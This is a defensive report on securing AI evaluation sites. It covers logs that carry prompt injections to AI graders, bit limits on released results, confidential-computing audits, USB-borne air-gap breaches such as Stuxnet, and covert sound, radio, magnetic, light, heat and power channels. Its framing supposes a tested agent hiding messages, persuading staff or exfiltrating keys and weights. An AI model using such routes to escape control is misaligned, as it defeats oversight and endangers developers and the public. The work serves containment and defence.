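A log can damage the system that receives it, even if it leaks nothing. The agent writes much of the log's content, including commands, messages and the text of files, and a log viewer or database may treat some of that text as instructions and run it. Guards can prevent many such attacks by passing only plain text with a limited set of characters, and researchers can open the log in a simple viewer that runs no scripts.

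Prompt injections are harder to filter because an instruction to a language model is ordinary text and passes every format check. If researchers give a transcript to another AI model to summarise or score, that model may follow instructions in it. Osborne Clarke reports that the UK's data protection regulator includes malicious instructions embedded in content among the security threats from AI.

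People who read a log are also at risk, because its text might lead them to run a command, open a link or approve a file for release, or might describe the run falsely. Researchers can check that description against separate logs of processes and network connections, like AgentCanary's, provided the agent cannot alter those separate logs.

According to Owl Cyber Defense's *Addressing Secure Cross Domain Log Data Aggregation for DCO CSfC*, the US government's Raise the Bar requires agencies to send logs from cross-domain systems to a separate secure enclave, where analysts can examine data that may be malicious. An evaluation site could similarly keep raw transcripts on computers with no connection to the office network.

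### Counting the bits that leave

A narrow output format limits leakage however clever the agent is. If an evaluation with 898 tasks releases only a pass or fail for each task, in a fixed order, there are 2^898 possible result files, so each file carries at most 898 bits, or about 112 bytes. One gigabyte of transcripts can carry eight billion bits, almost nine million times as much.

| What leaves after 898 tasks | The most it can carry |
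|---|---|
| The total number of passes | Just under 10 bits |
| Pass or fail for each task | 898 bits |
| Pass, fail or no result for each task | About 1,420 bits |
| A whole-number score from 0 to 100 for each task | About 5,980 bits |
| One gigabyte of transcripts | 8 billion bits |

These limits hold only if nothing else about the release can vary. Including each task's run time, rounded to one of 1,000 values, would add about 10 bits per task, ten times as much as the pass-or-fail result. File names, error messages and the time of release can also carry information. To keep to the limit, the guard can build a new file of fixed length and release it on a fixed schedule.

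Each release of a pass-or-fail file can carry 898 bits, so one hundred releases can carry 89,800 bits, or about 11 kilobytes, which is enough for a short attack program. Leaking a terabyte of weights would take almost nine billion releases, but a single release has room for three 32-byte passwords. Testers therefore have to keep passwords and keys out of the agent's reach by other means.

Narrow formats also discard information that evaluators need. A pass might mean that the agent broke in as intended, found the answer somewhere or tampered with the scoring program. A failure might come from a broken task. Evaluators have to read the transcript to tell these apart, often all of it, because the decisive step could be anywhere.

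Researchers can avoid most of the conflict by reading the transcripts inside the enclosure. The guard then automatically releases the scores and short findings that the researchers write. An agent might still influence those findings, but a note of 3,000 plain characters can carry at most 24,000 bits, and a person has chosen the words. Longer excerpts could go through individual review.

Researchers may not need to sit in the same room as the machines. Adam describes "access" cross-domain solutions, which send keyboard and mouse signals to a less sensitive network and bring back only video. No files move, so a malicious log can't infect the researcher's workstation. This suits a researcher whose own network is at least as sensitive as the enclosure. If the researcher worked from an ordinary office, the video would expose secret transcripts to a less protected network.

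### A governed output path for outside evaluators

In outside evaluations, the developer worries that the evaluator, rather than the agent, will steal the model. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), proposes a design that aims to prevent this while letting evaluators study the model's internal computations. Evaluators need that access because black-box tests cannot reliably detect suppressed capabilities or hazardous knowledge that a developer has failed to remove.

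The design starts with confidential computing, in which processors encrypt data in memory while they use it and produce signed evidence of which software is running. A standard interface gives evaluators analytical signals from the model but not its raw parameters. Everything the evaluator takes away passes through a "governed egress pipeline", which acts as a guard and is intended to limit the risk of extraction. The proposal includes a formal threat model and three ways to deploy the system, which divide trust differently among the participants.

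A bound like this holds only if the processors withstand attacks, including attacks by people with physical access to them, and information can leave only through the pipeline. The pipeline also has to keep a running total of disclosures across evaluations, since an evaluator could combine many small ones.

Deep access makes it much harder to keep the total small. Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes text. If one layer produces 10,000 activations of 16 bits each, a single word fragment yields 160,000 bits, about 178 times as much as the pass-or-fail file. The length of the list alone reveals one of the model's dimensions. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) says developers can regard even the size of the weights as highly sensitive. A strict pipeline would probably have to keep the activations inside and release only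 statistics about them.

Confidential computing protects a model and its data from whoever operates the computer. It doesn't stop an agent inside from using a network connection, so a hacking evaluation would still need its own isolation.

The ICML proposal describes confidential computing as ready for production use, but its evaluation interface still needs to be built and tested. The proposal recommends a pilot facility. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also finds a gap between the secure auditing systems that are possible and those in use.

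Two trials have begun to narrow that gap. McCann-Sayles and Verma, writing for the confidential-computing company Tinfoil, describe how the Brussels think tank Pour Demain tested a similar design. Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, a model with about 744 billion parameters, with tools attached for reading its activations. Confidential computing added 33–38% to the running time, compared with about 5–7% in ordinary use. Most of the difference arose because the tools made the main processor send many separate instructions to the graphics processors, and encryption slows that traffic. McCann-Sayles and Verma expect that better-designed tools could avoid some of the delay.

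*Double Blind Evals* (2026) reports the first evaluation of a proprietary frontier-class model in which cryptographic guarantees protected both the developer's trade secrets and the contents of the test. The main bottleneck for such work is now the time people spend on legal agreements and code review, rather than computing overhead. The operating system's source code is open, but the build process uses private signing keys, so outsiders cannot reproduce the exact builds and must still place some trust in the supplier. The next step is to extend the method to the multi-machine clusters that the largest models require.

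## Removable media, suppliers and staff: how real air gaps were crossed

If a site has no network link at all, people have to carry data in and out, usually on USB drives, discs or laptops. Attackers have used these deliveries to get into military, diplomatic and nuclear networks.

### Agent.btz in US military networks

In October 2008, NSA analysts noticed a program on a classified US military network trying to contact a computer outside it. The program was a worm, malware that copies itself from one machine to another. It had appeared on a NATO government's military computers that June, and a Finnish security firm had named it Agent.btz. *Cyber-intruder sparks massive federal response* (Nakashima, 2011) reports that the worm had infected SIPRNet, which carries secret material, and a separate network for top-secret intelligence.

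The worm had arrived on a thumb drive. William Lynn, then the US deputy defense secretary, wrote in *Defending a New Domain* (2010) that someone had put an infected drive into a military laptop at a base in the Middle East. According to an official news report, Garamone's *Lynn* (2010), that person was moving data from the unclassified network to the classified one. Officials who spoke to Nakashima thought it more likely that the infection began in Afghanistan, when someone used a drive at an internet café and then in a classified machine. Investigators collected thousands of drives but never identified the one that started the infection.

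Officials found no evidence that Agent.btz had contacted its controllers or sent them any secret documents. This may be because the networks were isolated. Shachtman (2010) notes in *Insiders Doubt 2008 Pentagon Hack Was Foreign Spy Attack* that both had only very thin connections to the public internet, so the worm could get in on a drive but would have struggled to send anything back. One officer told Shachtman that it was unclear whether any information got out.

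Nobody has settled who was responsible. Lynn blamed a foreign intelligence agency, and US officials suspected Russia, which denied it. Some of the officers who cleaned up the networks doubted that the infection was a deliberate attack, because Agent.btz was a variant of a common worm that the security company Symantec had rated a very low risk.

Even so, the clean-up took nearly 14 months. The head of US Strategic Command said that after more than a month he still could not find out how many computers were on the network. In November 2008 the Pentagon banned thumb drives worldwide. Officers in the field objected because they used the drives to download combat imagery and share reports. The Pentagon partly lifted the ban in 2010.

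### Stuxnet at Natanz

Stuxnet was a worm that sabotaged centrifuges at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant. Symantec's *W32.Stuxnet Dossier* (Falliere, O Murchu and Chien, 2011) concluded that the worm was built to reprogram industrial controllers and hide the changes from the plant's operators. It could do this without sending any data out, so blocking only outgoing traffic would not have prevented the damage.

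Each copy of Stuxnet kept a log of its spread, which let Symantec reconstruct much of the worm's route. The Star-Advertiser's *Stuxnet software worm hit 5 industrial facilities in Iran* reports that the researchers traced 12,000 infections to five starting points. Virus Bulletin's *Stuxnet infected Natanz plant via carefully selected targets* (2014) says all the infections began outside Natanz, contradicting earlier stories that the worm had escaped from the plant. Dark Reading's *Stuxnet Patient Zero Attack Targets Revealed* describes the first victims as five companies in Iran's supply chain for industrial control systems.

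Schneier on Security's *More on Stuxnet* quotes the control-systems expert Ralph Langner on why the attackers would start with contractors. Natanz had strong defences, and Langner mentions firewalls and data diodes. Its contractors were less secure but had permission to enter, and sooner or later they carried their mobile devices and USB sticks into the plant.

How Stuxnet travelled at each step is less certain. Kaspersky, another security company, found that the worm did not spread only through USB sticks, according to Help Net Security's *First victims of the Stuxnet worm revealed*. Researchers also questioned whether USB sticks had started the infections at the five companies.

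Press reports also describe an insider. The Times of Israel's *Dutch mole planted infamous Stuxnet virus in Iran's nuclear program* summarises a 2019 account, based on four unnamed intelligence sources, in which an Iranian engineer working for Dutch intelligence brought the worm into Natanz in 2007. Iran International's *New Revelations Shed More Light On Sabotage Of Iran Nuclear Program* reports that in 2024 the newspaper de Volkskrant instead named a Dutchman, Erik van Sabben. In that account, according to Cyber Daily, he installed water pumps that carried an early form of Stuxnet. The two accounts disagree about who the insider was, but either is compatible with the contractor route, because the infections Symantec traced began in 2009.

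A security team from Belarus found Stuxnet in 2010, according to the Center for Internet Security's *SATAn Targets Air-Gapped Computers with Data Theft, Spying*. Many people believe the United States and Israel created it. The evidence that Stuxnet crossed the air gap through contractors is much firmer than the evidence for any particular insider, because it comes from the worm's own logs.

### Seventeen toolkits that all used USB drives

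The security company ESET (2021) compared every publicly known malware toolkit for attacking air-gapped networks, including only those with an offline way to pass data between an isolated computer and the attacker. All 17 toolkits it counted used USB drives to cross the gap. ESET found no confirmed attack that used sound, radio or another covert physical channel.

Most of the toolkits first infect an internet-connected computer. When someone plugs a USB drive into that computer and later into an isolated one, the malware travels with it. A few toolkits involve no internet-connected computer and seem to need a collaborator on the site. About half can only carry stolen data out. The others can also bring in commands, though most accept only a few simple ones.

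All 17 toolkits were for spying, and at least one was also for sabotage. ESET is confident that well-resourced, persistent groups were behind them, but is less sure which groups. It describes some attributions as speculative or controversial, including the link between Agent.btz and the hacking group Turla. ESET knows three of the toolkits only from leaked documents and has never examined copies of them.

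That all 17 toolkits used USB drives is strong evidence that these are the usual carrier, but it doesn't rule out others. If 16% of all such toolkits used another carrier, a random sample of 17 would still miss them about 5% of the time (0.84^17). The sample also isn't random, because a USB drive leaves files that investigators can examine, whereas a radio signal may leave nothing.

### Cases since 2024

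In 2024, ESET reported that a group called GoldenJackal had attacked isolated computers at a South Asian embassy in Belarus from August 2019, and at a government organisation in an EU country from May 2022 to March 2024. USB drives again carried data both ways. In the embassy attack, a drive carried information about the isolated computer to an internet-connected one, which sent it to the attackers. The drive later carried programs back for the isolated computer to run.

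ESET discovered the tools in 2022 and later worked out that the same group had attacked the embassy three years earlier. It never learned how the attackers first got in. It found a tool on a connected computer that sent files from USB drives to the attackers, but did not find the component that must have copied files from the isolated computer onto the drive. ESET does not attribute the group to any state. One term in the code is a possible sign that the developers speak Russian, but ESET gives this little weight.

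In December 2025 the security company Zscaler found similar tools in a campaign by APT37. *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks* (Park, 2026) describes the group as backed by North Korea. The tools use removable drives to carry commands in and stolen data out, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korea's APT37 Expands Toolkit to Breach Air-Gapped Networks*. The magazine's article names no victim, so it is better evidence of what the tools can do than of a successful theft from a particular site.

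A case involving the Japanese army featured much simpler malware. In September 2026 the army published its findings on an infected USB drive at its regional headquarters in Itami. *陸自、マルウェア感染USBは隊員の持ち込みと判明 正規調達を経ず機密系システムで使用、入手経路は特定できず* (三村, 2026) reports that a member of the army had brought the drive in, against the rules, and that staff registered it during the response to the 2024 Noto earthquake. They used it from April 2024, including on systems isolated from the internet, and skipped the virus check required at every use. The army detected the malware in February 2025.

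Press reports in June 2026 had made the case sound worse. According to Newsweek's *Fake USB Sticks Spread China-Linked Virus in Japan's Army* (2026), the newspaper Nikkei reported, citing internal documents, that six of eight drives were infected and that staff had connected them to more than 50 computers. Nikkei also reported that a soldier's complaint about a slow computer led to the discovery, and it linked the malware to a Chinese hacking group. The defence ministry has not confirmed that link. The ministry says that the malware could only copy itself, and that investigators found no leak and no spread to the connected systems. They could not establish where the drive came from.

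### Why the cases give no failure rate

In these cases, attackers or careless staff carried malware across air gaps on removable media. Researchers cannot calculate from them how often air gaps fail, because the number of intrusions and the number of isolated networks are both largely secret.

Published cases also include only the attacks that somebody noticed. Security companies discover much new malware through reports that their products send automatically, and ESET points out that isolated computers send none. Nobody knows what share of the toolkits for attacking air-gapped networks investigators find. If they find half, the 17 known in 2021 imply a total of 34, and if they find one in ten, the total is 170.

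Several of the toolkits ESET studied were active for years before anyone exposed them. Antipov (2026), in *Китайские хакеры 10 лет шпионили внутри изолированной сети*, reports that Chinese hackers spied inside an isolated network undetected for ten years, though it is not clear that removable media played any part. The NSA noticed Agent.btz because the worm tried to contact its controllers. Malware that only waited for the next USB drive would not have been detected that way.

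In the known cases, people crossed the gap while doing work that the site needed. Troops moved data between networks, contractors serviced a plant, and soldiers responded to an earthquake. If a site forbids such transfers, staff who still have to do the work may find another way, perhaps with an unchecked drive.

### What an evaluation site has to carry

An evaluation site that hosts its own model needs regular deliveries too. The table lists the main ones and the precautions the cases suggest.

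| What moves | Direction | What could go wrong | Useful precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | In | Someone alters the files before delivery | Check a digital signature against a key that arrived separately |
| Software packages | In | A package contains hostile code from one of its many authors | Fix the list of versions and build the offline cache in advance |
| Security updates | In | The supplier is already compromised | Try each update on a separate test machine first |
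| Repair equipment | In and out | A contractor's laptop carries malware in or data out | Lend contractors a laptop that never leaves the site |
| Logs and scores | Out | Files carry secrets or hostile code | Pass them through a guard and open them on an isolated computer |

Spies had to find a way to run their code on an isolated computer. At an evaluation site, the testers run the agent themselves when they load the model and give it a command line. The agent still needs a way to get anything out, and the obvious one is whatever carries its logs to the researchers. It might also try to talk a member of staff into carrying something out, which ordinary malware cannot do.

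The risk also grows with the number of transfers. If each delivery had a hypothetical 1 in 1,000 chance of bringing in malware that the checks miss, a site that accepted one delivery a day for two years would have a 52% chance of at least one such failure (1 − 0.999^730). With one delivery a week, the chance would be about 10%. Testers can therefore reduce the risk by planning ahead and combining deliveries, provided that the risk comes mainly from the number of drives or visitors rather than the amount of data.

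### Defences and the evidence for them

The simplest defence is to remove the ports. SecurityWeek lists this among ESET's recommendations, along with cleaning drives before use, preventing programs from running directly from them and installing security updates. The NSA's *Mitigation Monday 3* advises that removing the hardware is more secure than disabling it in a computer's start-up settings, because people can bypass or reset the password that protects those settings.

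The US thumb-drive ban is the largest public trial of a related measure. New infections declined in early 2009, a few months after the ban began, but the military was also cleaning computers and neutralising the worm, so the ban's own effect is unclear. People could still move data on other media, and The Register's *US Air Force Pilots Used Malware-laden USB Drives* (2026) describes staff carrying data across on CDs.

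A site that can't do without removable media can restrict them to a dedicated transfer station. This separate computer reads each incoming drive, checks the files and copies the approved ones onto clean media that belong to the site, so the visitor's drive never connects to the isolated network. An inward-only diode can replace the clean media.

There is some evidence that transfer stations make attacks harder. The security company Trend Micro found that a group called Tropic Trooper expected military and government targets to check USB drives on a quarantined machine, so it looked for less secure organisations connected to them. In one case it moved from a military hospital to the military's physically isolated network. This detour suggests the attackers took the checks seriously, but it also means that a station protects a site only if every organisation with access has to use it.

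Scanning works best against known malware. The malware in the Japanese army case was of an old type, so the required check would probably have caught it on the first day if anyone had run the check. The army now records where each drive came from and is enforcing a check at every use. Because scanners can miss new attack code, material leaving the enclosure still needs a guard.

Security updates would also have blocked some of the known attacks. Urgent Communications' *USB devices the common denominator in all attacks on air-gapped systems* cites an ESET researcher's finding that many of the toolkits used flaws for which patches already existed. Isolated sites often fall behind on updates because each update has to be brought in. An evaluation site has to weigh the risk of bringing in an update against the risk of leaving a known flaw that an agent good at finding flaws could exploit. The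 toolkits ESET studied all attacked Windows, but that may only reflect what their victims used, so running Linux doesn't remove the need for updates.

Write-once discs prevent one trick that the toolkits rely on, in which the USB drive that brings files in also carries stolen data back out, as GoldenJackal's did. Once a disc has been written and closed, an isolated computer with a read-only disc drive cannot add anything to it. A terabyte of weights fits on ten 100-gigabyte discs. Logs can go out on a new disc that staff never bring back. The discs don't stop malware that was already among the files written to them, and a computer that can write discs can also write stolen data to one.

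Insiders can defeat most of these measures because they have permission to move data. After the Agent.btz clean-up, Chelsea Manning, a US Army intelligence analyst, took large amounts of classified material from a military network and gave it to WikiLeaks. emptywheel's *Operation Buckshot Yankee and WikiLeaks* notes that removable media was again the suspected carrier. Insiders are still a military concern, and Hindustan Times' *Insider threats, network air gaps, secret rooms* (2026) reports a warning from the head of India's air force about insiders and air-gapped defence networks.

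Two-person release makes it harder for an insider to act alone, because one person prepares a transfer and a second examines and approves it before the medium leaves the site. This would probably stop somebody from openly copying a whole database. It is less useful when a transcript contains a hidden message that neither person can see, or when the second person approves everything out of habit. None of these cases measures how well the method works.

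Supplier checks have a similar weakness. A valid digital signature shows that a file came from the holder of the signing key and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the supplier's computers were clean. Natanz's contractors were genuine suppliers, so checking their identity would not have revealed the infection. A site therefore has to inspect what trusted suppliers bring as carefully as anything else.

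## Sound, radio, light and heat: covert channels across an air gap

Even if a site has cut every cable and checked every drive, its computers still make noise, emit light and radio waves, warm the air and draw a varying current from the mains. All of these depend partly on what the computers are doing. For example, a program that keeps a processor busy makes the processor draw more power, which heats it and strengthens the magnetic field around it. If a nearby device can measure these changes, the program can use them to send a message.

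Computers can also leak data without any hostile program. *Analysis of Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Compromising Emissions* uses the term "compromising emanations" for signals that a device emits unintentionally and an outsider can use to reconstruct its data. Park, Yoo and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on Air-Gap Attacks*, reserve the term "air-gap attack" for cases where malware produces the signals on purpose. An agent that used its processor to signal to someone outside would be acting like that malware.

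Much of the public research comes from Guri and his colleagues at Ben-Gurion University in Israel. Independent groups have since built their own channels, with very mixed results.

### Sound

Computer speakers can produce tones too high for most adults to hear, and many microphones can pick them up. In *SmartAttack*, Guri (2025) tested a smartwatch as the receiver and reported transmission over more than 6 metres at up to 50 bits per second. The watch worked best with a clear path to the speaker, because the wearer's body could block the sound. Typing interfered very little.

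When a laptop's speakers sent 5 bits per second, the watch made no errors at any distance up to 9 metres. At 50 bits per second, it got 12.5% of the bits wrong at 6 metres, none at 7, all of them at 8 and none at 9. Guri suggests that reflected sound may explain the recovery at 9 metres. The error rates are all close to multiples of 1/24, so each test probably sent only about 24 bits, which is too few to establish a reliable range.

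A computer without ordinary speakers or microphones can still send or receive data by sound. *SPECTER* (Choi, Jung and Yoon, 2026) lists one channel that uses the small speaker on a motherboard, at up to 20 bits per second, and another that turns headphones into a microphone. Ben-Gurion University's *Mind the gap this researcher steals data with noise light and magnets* describes a channel that uses fan noise.

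### Radio and magnetic fields

A wire emits radio waves when the current in it changes rapidly. In *TEMPEST-LoRa*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2025) used the cable between a computer and its monitor as a transmitter. Their receivers were ordinary devices for LoRa, a long-range radio system that connects sensors and other small equipment, so an attacker might be able to use a receiver that someone else had already installed nearby.

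In an office, Sun and colleagues sent data at 21.6 kilobits per second over 10 metres and almost as fast over 40. On an open playground, a LoRa device received a correct message from as far as 87.5 metres away, but the experiment did not achieve the top speed at that distance. The 87.5 metres is also a best case, because it is the farthest point at which any 24-bit message arrived intact.

The signal passed through two concrete walls, each 25 centimetres thick, although it was then close to the weakest level the receivers could decode. The cables that Sun and colleagues tested all had ordinary metal shielding, which did not stop the signal either. The channel also worked with the screen dark.

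Servers often run without a monitor, so the emissions of their processors and memory may matter more at an evaluation site. *Air-Gap Electromagnetic Covert Channel* (Guri, 2024) describes a program that sent up to 1,000 bits per second to a phone with a one-dollar antenna by varying a processor's workload. The program needed no administrator rights and worked from inside a virtual machine. An agent's workload can therefore change the host's radio emissions even when a virtual machine stops the agent's code from reaching the host's files. Memory emissions can carry data faster. Sun and colleagues list an earlier experiment, BitJabber, that reached 100 to 300 kilobits per second within 3 metres.

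Other devices make poor transmitters. In *EMPhone*, Kim, An and Han (2025) got at most 0.77 bits per second from recent Samsung phones, and reception was reliable only within about a centimetre of the probe. An older method that worked on an earlier phone failed on all three newer models. Choi and colleagues controlled the power state of USB devices and detected the radio signal with an antenna touching the cable. They also read messages from a phone's charging status or a mouse's light, at 0.2 to 1.0 bits per second, but none of the five accessories they tried on their Ubuntu computer gave a usable signal.

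Magnetic channels are slow, but they can work through a Faraday cage, an enclosure of conducting material that blocks radio waves but can let slowly changing magnetic fields through. *ODINI* (2018) and *MAGNETO* (2018) describe channels that use a processor's magnetic field. According to Codekeeper's *ODINI malware bypasses Faraday cages*, ODINI reached 40 bits per second at 100 to 150 centimetres. MAGNETO sent 5 bits per second over 12.5 centimetres to a phone's magnetometer, the sensor behind its compass, even when the phone was inside a Faraday bag. The ranges are short because the field weakens roughly with the cube of the distance, so doubling the distance leaves about an eighth of its strength.

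### Light, heat and power lines

Optical channels need a camera or light sensor that can see the source. Ben-Gurion University describes an experiment in which a camera on a drone outside a window read the flickering of a hard drive's indicator light. *Visible-Spectrum Optical Covert Channels in Commodity Smart Lighting* (Noever, 2026) lists a reported rate of up to 4,000 bits per second for this light in its comparison of earlier work.

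Noever sent data from a smart bulb through small, hard-to-notice changes in its colour and brightness. A camera inside the lampshade or immediately beside it received 0.24 to 0.44 bits per second. With the smallest colour change, the two-letter message "hi" got through, but two longer messages failed, one of them after a nearby computer screen turned off and changed the light in the room. The bulb took its commands over a wireless network, so a site without smart bulbs is not exposed to this method.

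Heat is slower still. *BitWhisper* (2015) describes how one computer can warm another beside it, whose built-in temperature sensors detect the change. Choi and colleagues give the channel's rate as 1 to 8 bits per hour. Most of these channels only carry data out, but heat can carry messages both ways, so an attacker could also use it to send short commands in.

A computer's workload also changes the current it draws. *PowerHammer* (2018) describes a channel that uses a sensor on the electrical wiring to measure these changes. The reported rates are 10 and 1,000 bits per second, depending on where the attacker taps the wiring. The attacker doesn't need to be in the same room as the computer or to see it.

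| Channel | Experiment and receiver | Distance | Bits per second | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Guri: computer speaker to smartwatch | Over 6 m | Up to 50 | Clear path to the speaker works best |
| Radio | Sun and colleagues: video cable to LoRa device | 10 m | 21,600 | Office |
| Radio | Sun and colleagues: video cable to LoRa device | 87.5 m | Not measured at this distance | Open playground, 24-bit messages |
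| Radio | Kim and colleagues: phone to laboratory probe | Up to about 1 cm | Up to 0.77 | Office |
| Magnetic | *ODINI*: processor to magnetic sensor | 1–1.5 m | 40 | Can work through a Faraday cage |
| Magnetic | *MAGNETO*: processor to phone | 12.5 cm | 5 | Works with the phone in a Faraday bag |
| Light | Noever: smart bulb to camera | In or beside the lampshade | 0.24–0.44 | Steady room light |
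| Heat | *BitWhisper*: computer to computer | Side by side | 0.0003–0.002 | Steady room temperature |
| Mains current | *PowerHammer*: computer to sensor on the wiring | Along the wiring | 10 or 1,000 | Access to the wiring |

*Whispering Devices* (Lavaud, Gerzaguet, Gautier and colleagues, 2021), a survey of unwanted signals from electronic equipment, describes the electromagnetic ones as the most critical. The table supports this, since only the video cable combined a range of tens of metres with a data rate of thousands of bits per second. None of the experiments from 2025 and 2026 used a rack of AI servers. Such a rack draws far more power than an office computer, which could make its signals stronger, but its fans and neighbouring machines also produce more noise.

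### Why distance and noise lower the rate

Shannon's limit gives the highest rate at which a receiver can recover data with as few errors as it likes:

C = B log2(1 + S/N)

C is the rate in bits per second, and B is the bandwidth, the range of frequencies the channel uses, in hertz. S and N are the power of the signal and the power of the noise at the receiver.

A receiver can distinguish many slightly different signals if they are much stronger than the noise. As the signal weakens, the noise hides these differences and each measurement provides less information. When the signal is very weak, the receiver has to listen for a long time to detect a single bit reliably.

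Distance therefore lowers the data-rate limit only slightly while the signal is strong, but much more once it is weak. In open space, doubling the distance cuts the power of a radio signal to a quarter. If S/N starts at 1,000, it falls to 250, and the limit drops from about 10 to 8 bits per second for each hertz of bandwidth. If S/N starts at 0.01, the same doubling cuts the limit by almost three-quarters.

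In Guri's tests with a powered loudspeaker sending 50 bits per second, the signal was about 600 times as strong as the noise at 1 metre but only 9 times as strong at 9 metres. An attacker can increase the range by sending data more slowly. In Sun and colleagues' outdoor tests, the fastest setting reached 53 metres, while one with about a twentieth of that nominal speed reached 87.5 metres.

Shannon's limit is a maximum, and the rates achieved in experiments may be well below it. For example, a channel with a bandwidth of 1,000 hertz and an S/N of 9 has a limit of about 3,300 bits per second. Because a published rate may not be the most that physics allows, site designers need to leave a margin for better receivers.

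### Minutes for a key, centuries for the weights

One terabyte of model weights contains 8 × 10^12 bits, which would take about 250 years to send at 1,000 bits per second. A 4,096-bit cryptographic key would take just under seven minutes, even at 10 bits per second. The table also covers a 10-kilobyte file, such as a short attack program.

| Rate | 4,096-bit key | 10-kilobyte file | One terabyte of weights |
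|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits per hour (heat) | 21 days | 14 months | 114 million years |
| 10 bits per second | 7 minutes | 2.2 hours | 25,000 years |
| 1,000 bits per second | 4 seconds | 80 seconds | 250 years |
| 21,600 bits per second | 0.2 seconds | 4 seconds | 12 years |
| 300,000 bits per second | 0.01 seconds | 0.3 seconds | 10 months |

Small secrets can therefore leak at rates too slow to steal a large model. The bottom row is the most worrying for developers, but it requires BitJabber to run at its top speed without a break, with a receiver within 3 metres. Smaller models are less protected, because 10 gigabytes of weights would take about three days to send at that speed.

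These times assume that every bit carries useful data. In practice, some bits are needed to mark where a message starts and to correct errors. Noever's colour channel needed 214 light signals to deliver the 16 bits of "hi", or about 13 signals per bit. With the same overhead, the seven-minute key would take about an hour and a half, which still fits in one night.

### What the experiments take for granted

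In describing air-gap attacks, Park and colleagues assume that the isolated computers have only wired connections, that malware has already infected one of them, and that nothing interferes with the signal on its way to the receiver. Malware usually gets in on removable media, but an agent under test is already inside the isolated system.

The sender also needs a cooperating receiver within range. Someone has to place a device there or take over one that is already there, and the device has to recognise the signal as a message. Malware authors can arrange this in advance, but it is much less clear that an agent under test would have such a receiver. Without one, the agent could vary a computer's emissions, but no message would reach anyone.

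Some experiments have further requirements. Choi and colleagues assume that the attacker has administrator rights on the isolated computer, and their method also needs a malicious app on the phone that receives the signal. The sender gets no acknowledgement, as with a data diode, but it can repeat the message.

Similar methods can also carry data inside one machine. *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem* (2026) reports a channel that carries 20 to 50 bits per second between two graphics processors in the same server. Air gaps and room shielding do not prevent this kind of transfer.

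### Has anyone used them outside a laboratory?

There is little public evidence that attackers have used these channels. ESET compared 17 toolkits and found no confirmed case. In 2013 the security researcher Dragos Ruiu reported that malware he named badBIOS seemed to communicate between computers by ultrasound, but nobody has publicly confirmed this.

The nearest case with firmer evidence involved special hardware. The Register's *Air gaps* (2015) reports that the NSA had built systems that could steal data from an air-gapped computer through an attached malicious USB device, which sent the data by radio to a receiver about 13 kilometres away. This shows that an intelligence agency thought radio theft worth the effort. It is weak evidence for channels that use a computer's own parts, because they have no purpose-built transmitter and far shorter ranges.

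The lack of a confirmed case doesn't prove that none has occurred, because spies have little reason to announce a success.

Critics say these attacks are impractical. The Register argues that some demonstrations will fail in messy real conditions, and Park and colleagues find that short distances and low speeds limit the attacks' use. The laboratory results support both points. A screen turning off ruined one of Noever's messages, and the older method that Kim and colleagues tried failed on newer phones.

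Guri's explanation of his research partly answers the critics. According to Ben-Gurion University, he began this work because everyone was discussing how to get into an isolated network and nobody was discussing how to get information out. That is a good reason to study the channels, but it doesn't show that they are dependable. Sun and colleagues answer the critics more directly. They acknowledge that earlier attacks needed short distances and specialised receivers, but their own experiment largely removes both requirements.

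An unreliable channel may also be good enough to leak a small secret. At 10 bits per second, malware could send a 4,096-bit key about 70 times in an eight-hour night. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 97% (1 − 0.95^70). Repetition helps much less if the cause of failure, such as a closed door or a phone left in another room, lasts all night.

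USB drives are usually easier for an attacker to use than sound, radio, light or heat, which may be why most known cases involve USB drives. If a site controls its removable media well, these physical channels become relatively more attractive.

### Defences and their costs

Distance is the simplest defence, because it weakens every signal that spreads through the air. *COVID-bit* (2022), an earlier account of Guri's processor-radio channel, advises in its subtitle keeping at least 2 metres from an air-gapped computer. A circle with that radius covers about 13 square metres and fits inside a room. Keeping everyone 87.5 metres away, the range of the LoRa experiment, requires about 2.4 hectares of controlled land, which few sites in a city have.

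Governments address the problem through TEMPEST, a set of standards that the NSA and NATO established to limit emissions from computers, according to Sun and colleagues. Much of the detail is secret. Under TEMPEST zoning, planners place equipment according to how strongly it emits and how much the signals weaken before they reach ground outside the site's control, so equipment with stronger emissions goes deeper inside the building. Installers also keep cables that carry secrets apart from other wiring so that signals can't pass from one to the other. Zoning can save money because not every room needs the same protection, but someone has to measure the building and check it again after changes.

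Shielding can partly make up for a lack of distance on a small site. In open space, a shield that lets through one ten-thousandth of a radio signal's power cuts the signal's range to about a hundredth, which would reduce 87.5 metres to less than 1. The shield has to cover the whole room, including its doors and the points where cables enter. Sun and colleagues say that only a few highly confidential users, such as the military, can afford large shielded areas. The mains supply also needs filters to weaken signals that leave through the wiring. An ordinary radio shield may not stop a slowly changing magnetic field, and an extra metre or two of distance may be a cheaper way to protect against magnetic channels.

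Removing parts costs much less. A server used for evaluations has little need for speakers, microphones, Wi-Fi or Bluetooth, and staff can cover its indicator lights or keep the server in a windowless room. Guri calls the removal of audio hardware "audio-gapping" and considers it highly effective. Covering the lights is somewhat inconvenient for technicians, who use them to find faults. The server still needs its fans, so staff who are worried about data leaking through fan noise also need to keep microphones away.

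A ban on phones and smartwatches removes the most likely receivers from the room. It looks cheap, but Guri warns that people may try to get round it, that checking them takes staff time, and that a complete ban can reduce productivity. Such a ban can fail, as it did when the soldier in Japan brought in a USB drive against the rules. Lockers and searches at the entrance make it stronger, but they don't affect a radio receiver in the building next door.

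Monitoring can catch some of the remaining channels, but it also produces false alarms. Ultrasonic detectors are expensive, and Guri notes that motion sensors and industrial machinery can set them off. LoRa-compatible signals are hard to detect because they closely resemble legitimate traffic. Choi and colleagues suggest logging repeated changes in the power state of USB devices, but they have not tested a detector, and malware with administrator rights might alter the logs. Monitoring equipment outside the isolated computers is harder for that malware to reach.

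Jamming adds noise to a channel, which lowers S/N and with it Shannon's limit. Sun and colleagues consider radio jamming infeasible in practice because it would interfere with Wi-Fi and medical equipment, and an attacker could move to another frequency. Ultrasonic jamming can also interfere with medical and industrial sensors.

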